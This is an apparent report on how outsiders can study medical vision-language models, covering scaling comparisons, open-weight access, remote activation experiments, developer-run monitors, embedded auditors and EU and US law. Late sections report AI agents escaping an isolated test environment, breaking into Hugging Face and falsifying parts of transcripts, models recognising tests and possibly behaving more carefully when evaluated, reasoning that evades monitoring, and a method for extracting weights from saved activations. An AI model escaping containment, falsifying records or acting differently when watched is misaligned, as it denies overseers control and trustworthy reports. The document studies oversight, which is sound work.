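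Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the remaining gap comes from size. Among open models, size isn't decisive. Intern-S2-Preview, a general scientific model with 35B parameters, averaged 59.90%, about the same as a medical model almost seven times as large.

The last row of the table is the best evidence about medical training because the model in *ClinFusion* (2026) is built on Qwen3-VL-32B. It also has extra image encoders, so the 3.5-point gain can't be attributed to medical data alone. The laboratory concludes that medical training currently adds less than a new generation of general models does. In July 2025, *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (2025) found that medical models often matched or beat larger general ones.

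### Where a 35B model beat GPT-6.2-Sol

Sage-Med-Preview has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The laboratory built it by further training Intern-S2-Preview on medical images and text. Sage-Med-Preview beat GPT-6.2-Sol on several kinds of task and did much worse than it on others.

| Test (score in %) | Sage-Med-Preview | GPT-6.2-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Five broad tests of medical images | 80.05 | 76.81 |
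| Questions about several images (MedFrameQA) | 65.52 | 62.78 |
| Changes between chest X-rays (TemMed-Bench) | 46.55 | 40.01 |
| Nine tasks on private hospital data | 57.72 | 51.24 |
| Ear disease, one of the private tasks | 41.40 | 23.00 |
| College-level questions with medical figures | 69.54 | 86.18 |
| Drawing a box around a finding (MedSG-Bench) | 30.74 | 64.25 |

On the public test in the last row, GPT-6.2-Sol is about twice as accurate as the other model at locating findings. The laboratory describes the two models as comparable at this task, which may be true of its average over three tests, two of them private.

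The results on the nine private tasks are more impressive because the laboratory did not train on data from the hospitals that supplied them. However, the laboratory chose the tasks, and some are small, such as the brain tumour test with 70 cases. Sage-Med-Preview seems to do best where training on specialised images helps and worst on questions that need broad knowledge.

Researchers would need access to Sage-Med-Preview's internals to find out why it reads ear images better than GPT-6.2-Sol. As of early December 2026, Sage-Med-Preview did not appear to have a public download page, though researchers can get several of the other models.

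| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, 7B, 14B and 32B | Downloadable |
| Hulu-Med 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B | Developers link to both on Hugging Face |
| Lingshu 7B and 32B | Downloadable |
| BiMediX2 70B | Downloadable, for non-commercial use |
| ClinFusion 8B and 32B | Listed as open-source in the evaluation |
| Sage-Med-Preview 35B-A3B | No sign of a release |
| GPT-6.2-Sol | Closed |

ZJU-AI4H's *Hulu-Med-30A3*, the developers' page for the 30B model, also gives instructions for running the 235B model. *BiMediX2-70B* offers the weights of a 70B medical model from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Outsiders can now study the internals of medical models far larger than MedGemma 27B, though most experiments on internals so far have used much smaller models.

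### What else changes with size

Models that share a name often differ in more than size. Golden and Pilgrim present the 27B multimodal version of MedGemma as adding the ability to interpret patients' health records over time, but besides being larger, it had training data on such records that the 4B version lacked.

As noted earlier, MedGemma 27B changed its answer less often than the 4B model when a question was reworded, but it usually gave the same answer when a blank image replaced the X-ray. It may rely on text because its language model is larger or because it was trained on written records. A team could separate these explanations by running the blank-image test on the general Gemma 3 models at 4B and 27B, which had no such medical training. If the larger Gemma also kept its answer more often than the smaller one when the image was blank, size would be the more likely cause.

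*Hulu-Med* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. The 7B and 32B versions start from Qwen2.5 language models, but the 14B version starts from the newer Qwen3. A curve through all three would therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of a newer generation of language model.

The 7B and 32B versions are a better pair for comparing sizes because they share a language model generation, an image encoder design and a three-stage training process. The 7B model sometimes wrote better radiology reports, so extra size didn't reliably help. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that medical training matters most for reports, but the result doesn't support that conclusion because both models had that training.

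Another team could fill the gap in this family by training a 14B version from Qwen2.5, which would give three comparable sizes. Jiang and colleagues trained on public and synthetic data, released their training code, and put the compute at about 4,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours for models from 7B to 32B.

An experiment in *Sage-Med* gives an idea of how large such confounds can be. The laboratory put two general models, both with 35B parameters and 3B active, through the same three stages of medical fine-tuning. Intern-S2-Preview finished 2.72 points ahead of Qwen3.5. The five medical series gained about as much on images between their smallest and largest members, though on different tests.

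Averages can also hide tasks on which a larger model is worse. Saxena and colleagues gave 19 open models from four general families the same 29,386 questions. For each pair within a family, they counted the questions in each category that only one of the two models got right:

$$\text{Net} = n(\text{only the smaller is right}) - n(\text{only the larger is right})$$

On 150 visual puzzles, for example, Qwen3-VL 4B solved 45 that the 30B version missed and missed 9 that the 30B version solved, for a Net of 36. The 4B model's accuracy was 84%, and the 30B model's was 60%.

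Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases with a Net of at least 5, out of 10,434 comparisons. Many are probably noise, since only 133 had a p-value below 0.05 even before correction for the number of comparisons. The puzzle result is too lopsided to be chance, but "larger" is ambiguous there because the 30B version is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3B parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B version. When they dropped all mixture-of-experts models, 193 cases remained.

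The same count would also help in medical safety tests. A hospital that replaces a 7B model with a 32B one may see average accuracy rise while the new model misses pneumothoraces that the old one found. If the hospital calculated Net separately for each diagnosis, it could see this before switching models.

### Seven sizes of one model in DISSECT

*DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tracked one failure across model sizes, using 12,000 school-level chemistry and biology questions that a person can't answer without the picture. Each model first answered from the picture. In a second condition, it described the picture and then answered from its own description, with the picture removed.

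If a model does better in the second condition, its description must have contained information that the model failed to use when answering directly from the picture. The table shows results on the chemistry questions for GPT-5 and some models from InternVL3, an open general family.

| Model | From the picture (%) | From its own description (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 1B | 33.6 | 43.5 | 9.9 |
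| InternVL3 8B | 50.3 | 58.7 | 8.4 |
| InternVL3 38B | 58.6 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| InternVL3 78B | 62.4 | 68.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 (size unknown) | 71.2 | 72.0 | 0.8 |

All 15 open models in the study did better from their own descriptions, in both subjects. The three closed models showed almost no difference.

Kukreja and colleagues checked whether the extra step helped only because it gave the models more time to reason. Asking InternVL3 78B to think step by step raised its score only from 62.4% to 64.7%. It scored 63.6% when it wrote a description but could still see the picture while answering, so most of the benefit came from taking the picture away.

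The paper concludes that the fault lies in the connector or in how the language model attends to the image. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment looked only at outputs. Testing the hypothesis would require activation patching or probes, which are possible because the weights are open.

Models in the same family can also differ in more than size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), which tested several InternVL and Qwen series, notes that larger models in a series often have different image encoders and connectors. The shrinking difference in the table may therefore partly reflect a better encoder.

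Extrapolating such a trend to closed models is risky. In InternVL3, the difference fell by about 0.54 points with each doubling in size, and at that rate it would drop below one point at roughly 90 trillion parameters. In Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 9.5 points at 3B to 5.6 at 72B, which would put it below one point at about 3 trillion. These estimates differ by a factor of 30, even though the two families look alike over the measured range. GPT-5 more likely differs in its design or training than in size alone.

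Medical researchers could run the same test on X-rays through any text API. A model would have the same fault if it correctly described a shadow on the lung but then answered "normal" when given the image.

### What it costs to study a 235B model

At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes. The listing on Hugging Face gives Hulu-Med-14B about 15 billion parameters, and the files on ZJU-AI4H's *Hulu-Med-14B* page add up to 30.4 GB, as expected. Hulu-Med-235B therefore needs

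$$235 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 470 \text{ GB}$$

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of memory, which leaves some room for the computation. As with MedGemma 2 26B, all the experts must be in memory, including those that a given token doesn't use.

Recording activations takes storage as well. MedGemma 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream 5,376 numbers wide, so saving every layer takes

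$$62 \times 5{,}376 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.67 \text{ MB per token}$$

An X-ray of 256 tokens takes 171 MB. Saving every layer for all 377,110 images in MIMIC-CXR would take about 64 TB.

Few experiments need all of that data. If the team averages the image tokens into one vector per layer, as Zhu and colleagues did for their probes, the total falls to about 250 GB. Keeping only one layer reduces it to 4 GB. However, after averaging, a small nodule visible in one token contributes only 1/256 of the result, so a probe may miss it even though the model has the information.

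Full fine-tuning needs much more memory. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 3.8 TB for a 235B model. That would fill six eight-GPU servers before processing any images. A university group that can rent one large server could therefore probe or patch Hulu-Med-235B but probably couldn't retrain all of it.

### From a small model to a large one

A finding on a small model is enough for some claims. If a probe recovers a pneumothorax that a 7B model reported as absent, that proves a model can hold information it leaves out of its answer. Showing that GPT-6.2-Sol does the same requires more evidence, and the small model's exact error rate almost certainly won't apply to it.

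*CRAFT* found that misleading text could override signs of pneumonia in Hulu-Med 4B, with the strongest effect in the model's middle layers. A team that wanted to extend this finding to GPT-6.2-Sol should first check through the API whether misleading text changes its answers, because if it doesn't, there is no effect to explain.

If it does, the team could repeat the patching in Hulu-Med 7B and 32B, comparing layers by relative depth because larger models usually have more of them. It could then record a prediction of where the effect will appear in the 235B model before testing it. A correct prediction for a model seven times larger would be much better evidence than a curve fitted after the results are known.

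The team would also need to test a model family that isn't built on Qwen. Lingshu, Hulu-Med and ClinFusion all are, so agreement among them may reflect something specific to Qwen. MedGemma would be a better check because it is built on Gemma. In the earlier experiments with hidden instructions, one result held in both Gemma and Llama but another didn't, so a result from one family may not carry over to another.

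Finally, the team could use the mechanism to make a prediction that can be checked in GPT-6.2-Sol's outputs. If the text overrides information the model has already taken from the image, asking the model to describe the X-ray before it sees the text should reduce the errors. Fewer errors would support the claim but not prove it, since the same change could also reduce errors caused by a different mechanism.

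Even consistent results across open models can fail to transfer. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again after $s$ successes in $n$ trials:

$$P = \frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

In *DISSECT*, all 15 open models did substantially better when answering from their own descriptions of the images. The rule of succession therefore gives a 94% chance (16/17) that the next model will too, but none of the three closed models did. The rule assumes that the next model comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and outsiders don't know whether a closed model does. It may have different training data or a different connector. It may also describe the image in hidden reasoning before it answers, a possibility that Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge.

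This uncertainty matters less when researchers are deciding what to test. A dangerous failure in a 4B model is a good reason to look for the same failure in a closed model, because a few hundred API calls cost little and a missed pneumothorax can kill. Neither the absence of a failure in a small model nor the closed model's size is a good reason to skip the test. For example, a hospital would be wrong to assume that GPT-6.2-Sol must read ear images at least as well as a 35B model.

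## Arrangements between full closure and open weights

A developer can let outsiders study part of a closed model without giving them its weights. Google did this with an early chest X-ray model, whose interface returned each image's embedding but gave no access to the encoder.

### Bias in Google's X-ray embeddings

Google's chest X-ray foundation model was an image encoder with no language model attached. Researchers sent it X-rays and trained small classifiers on the vectors it returned. This approach was appealing because it takes few labelled images. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites Google's AUROC of 0.95 for detecting tuberculosis after training on only 45 X-rays.

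Glocker and colleagues tested whether such classifiers work equally well for different groups of patients. They used 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients from CheXpert, a public dataset, and kept 38,240 of the images for testing. They compared the classifiers with DenseNet-121, an ordinary image network already trained on the same CheXpert training images.

They looked first at the vectors themselves. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and in both models the first three directions mainly reflected disease. The team balanced the test images for age and disease, then checked whether men and women, or patients of different races, were distributed differently along those directions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures this by the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions:

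$$D = \sup_x |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|$$

Here $F_A(x)$ is the share of group A with a value of at most $x$. If 60% of women and 45% of men fall below some point, $D$ is at least 0.15. There were 12 tests, because one comparison by sex and three by race were each made along three directions.

| | Google's encoder | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a significant difference between groups | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
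| Variance captured by the first three directions | 37% | 53% |

The second row suggests that Google's vectors contained more information unrelated to disease. This is hardly a fault in an encoder meant for tasks its developers hadn't foreseen, and a difference between groups is harmful only if it makes a classifier less accurate.

The team therefore trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on Google's vectors. They set each one's threshold so that 20% of patients without the condition got a false alarm, and scored each patient group by

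$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

In an invented example, a classifier that finds 80% of cases overall, with 20% false alarms, has a $J$ of 0.60. If it finds 75% of cases in one group, with 22% false alarms, its $J$ for that group is 0.53, or about 12% lower. The real gaps were of similar size. For fluid around the lung, $J$ was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For recognising an X-ray with no finding, it was 6.8 to 7.8% lower for female patients. All three classifiers also did worse overall than DenseNet-121, which had smaller gaps between groups.

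This is good evidence that, at least on this dataset, classifiers built as Google intended would have served some patients worse, but it is weaker evidence that Google's encoder was unusually biased. Training on CheXpert had adjusted all of DenseNet-121's layers, while Google's encoder stayed frozen, and Glocker and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference. They could have tested this without more access by freezing a DenseNet trained only on ordinary photographs and training the same three classifiers on its vectors.

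Other questions required more than embeddings. Without the weights, the team couldn't retrain the encoder to see whether the gaps would shrink, or find the layer at which information about sex and race became prominent. They also couldn't establish where the bias came from. More than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 training X-rays came from India. The team thought this might have contributed to the bias, but testing that would require the training data as well as the weights. Google has since released a later version of the model for download, so researchers can now run the retraining experiment on that version.

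Embeddings carry some risk for the developer, because someone who collects enough of them can train a second encoder to reproduce them, much as distillation trains a small model on another model's outputs. They also carry some risk for patients. A hospital that shares embeddings instead of X-rays may still reveal a patient's sex or race, since the study found that embeddings differed by both. Google decided who could use the interface and could have withdrawn it, as it later withdrew MedLM.

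### Sending an experiment to a remote model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, runs large models on its own GPUs and lets researchers read and change the models' activations from a laptop. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes the service and the software library that researchers use with it.

Suppose a team wants to repeat the *CRAFT* patching experiment, in which a misleading note overrides signs of pneumonia, on a model too large for its own computers. It would take these steps:

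1. The team writes ordinary Python code that names the layer to copy from the clean run and the place to insert it in the misled run.
2. NNsight, the library, records these operations as a graph instead of carrying them out at once.
3. It converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF. The researcher only has to add the setting `remote=True`.
4. NDIF's GPUs, each holding a slice of the model, carry out the graph as the model runs.
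5. The server gathers the results and stores them for the team to collect.

The service needs to send only the values the team requests, such as the margin between the right and wrong answers, which is one number per run. It also spares each group the cost of its own large server.

NDIF hosts open-weight models. It has to load a model's weights to run it, so it can't offer GPT-6.2-Sol or Med-Gemini. Its operators choose the models, within developers' licences. It has mainly offered general-purpose language models, and its 2024 pilot let researchers work on Llama 3.1 405B. A team that wants a particular medical model may have to ask NDIF to host it or run NNsight on a rented server.

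A closed developer could run similar software on its own servers, but would have to be careful about what it returned. Many steps inside a transformer multiply a vector by a fixed matrix of weights, $y = Wx$. If a researcher can save both the input and the output of such a step, and collects as many linearly independent inputs as each vector has numbers, the weights follow from school algebra:

$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

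The columns of $X$ are the saved inputs, and the columns of $Y$ are the matching outputs. In MedGemma 27B, each vector has 5,376 numbers and each X-ray supplies 256 tokens, so 21 X-rays could in principle be enough to recover one matrix. Rounding and similar-looking image patches would make recovery harder in practice, but a thief could send more images.

The developer could prevent this by returning only summaries, such as a probe's accuracy or a patching score. Researchers could still use these to test whether a closed model's activations distinguish X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one. Summaries would be much less useful for exploratory work, in which researchers look through activations because they don't yet know what to measure.

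Remote access doesn't solve the problem with hospital records either. PhysioNet's rule against sharing MIMIC data seems to prohibit sending it to NDIF's servers as well as to a company's API.

### Monitors that only the developer can run

Developers of closed models can already do all of this themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, the tools that turn activations into sentences, in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test even though it hadn't written this in its output, and the team supported these findings with other methods.

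This would also matter in medicine, because if a closed model recognised the 60 triage cases as a test and answered them more carefully than it would answer a real patient, researchers with only a text API might never find out. Nobody has shown that this happens with triage. Anthropic could look for it in Claude's activations, but the verbalisers it released work on open models, so outsiders can test the method but can't check the findings about Opus.

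Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the high rate of unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues found in the released verbalisers' descriptions.

Lindsey also gives a reason developers may come to depend on them more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hospital that reads a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis may therefore learn less from them with each new generation of models.

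These monitors don't expose the weights to anyone new, but they can create copies of private information. Because verbalisers sometimes quote the input, a description of the activations for a discharge letter could contain part of the letter. A provider that promised a hospital it would retain no data would have to apply that promise to the monitor's records too. Anthropic decides which monitors to run on its models and how much of the results to publish.

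### Auditors inside the company

An outside auditor can check a developer's account of its own monitoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, did several such reviews in 2026, but they covered catastrophic risks, not medical errors.

An auditor's conclusions can depend on what material it sees. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

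That review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic announced broader access on 15 October, and says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but it can still require redactions.

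In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

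METR drew on the private report and other internal data for its public *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He says METR has too few staff, and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. He is right that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. In October, METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which seems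 to weaken the charge that it can't be independent.

Even auditors inside a company may find that the model they need to examine is no longer available. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

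Investigators could still recover a model's activations after an incident by running the transcript through the model again, as Hauke and colleagues did with Gemma's answers, but only if someone has kept the exact model and an accurate transcript. If a patient died after following a closed model's advice, investigators would need the provider to have kept both. Henry also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing methods struggle with large models acting over long tasks. A single answer about an X-ray would be easier for these methods to handle.

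Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, and the key worked only for public models. Theft of a closed model's weights would be far more serious, which is a good reason to have auditors work on the AI company's machines.

No comparable arrangement is known for Med-Gemini, but one would help answer some questions that outsiders can't. An auditor at Google could count how often "basilar ganglia" appears in the private training reports and publish the number without releasing any patient's report, though other researchers still couldn't repeat the count. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

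### What the law requires

Among outsiders, only regulators and the bodies that certify products have a right under EU law to look inside a model. The most relevant American rules mostly call for documents from companies.

| Rule | Who gets access | To what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model, through an API or other technical means, including source code |
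| EU AI Act, high-risk medical devices | The body that certifies the device | Training and test data, and the model's parameters if other checks prove insufficient |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025), voluntary | Independent evaluators whom the developer accepts | The most capable version of a model with serious risks, including its written reasoning |
| US Food and Drug Administration, draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | The agency's reviewers | Documents on the model, its data and its performance across patient groups |
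| California's SB 53 (2025) | Nobody outside | The largest developers must publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks |

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models, including the power to fine a provider that refuses access. The rules for medical devices won't apply before August 2027. They come closest to providing the access that Glocker and colleagues lacked, since a certifier that suspected bias in an X-ray model could ask for the training data and, as a last resort, the weights. But the certifier must first show that less access would not be enough, and trade secret law still protects what it sees.

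These rights also depend on a product's intended use. A company that sells a system to detect pneumothorax has to satisfy medical device regulators. A general-purpose chat model that does the same task may fall outside device rules if its provider doesn't present it as a medical tool, although the rules for general-purpose models can still apply.

In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge leaves the companies considerable choice over who gets access.

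Under the rules in the table, a university radiologist who suspects that a closed model misses collapsed lungs in women has no right to see its activations. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent for models of the Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks to society. Under that act, a regulator rather than the platform decides which researchers qualify.
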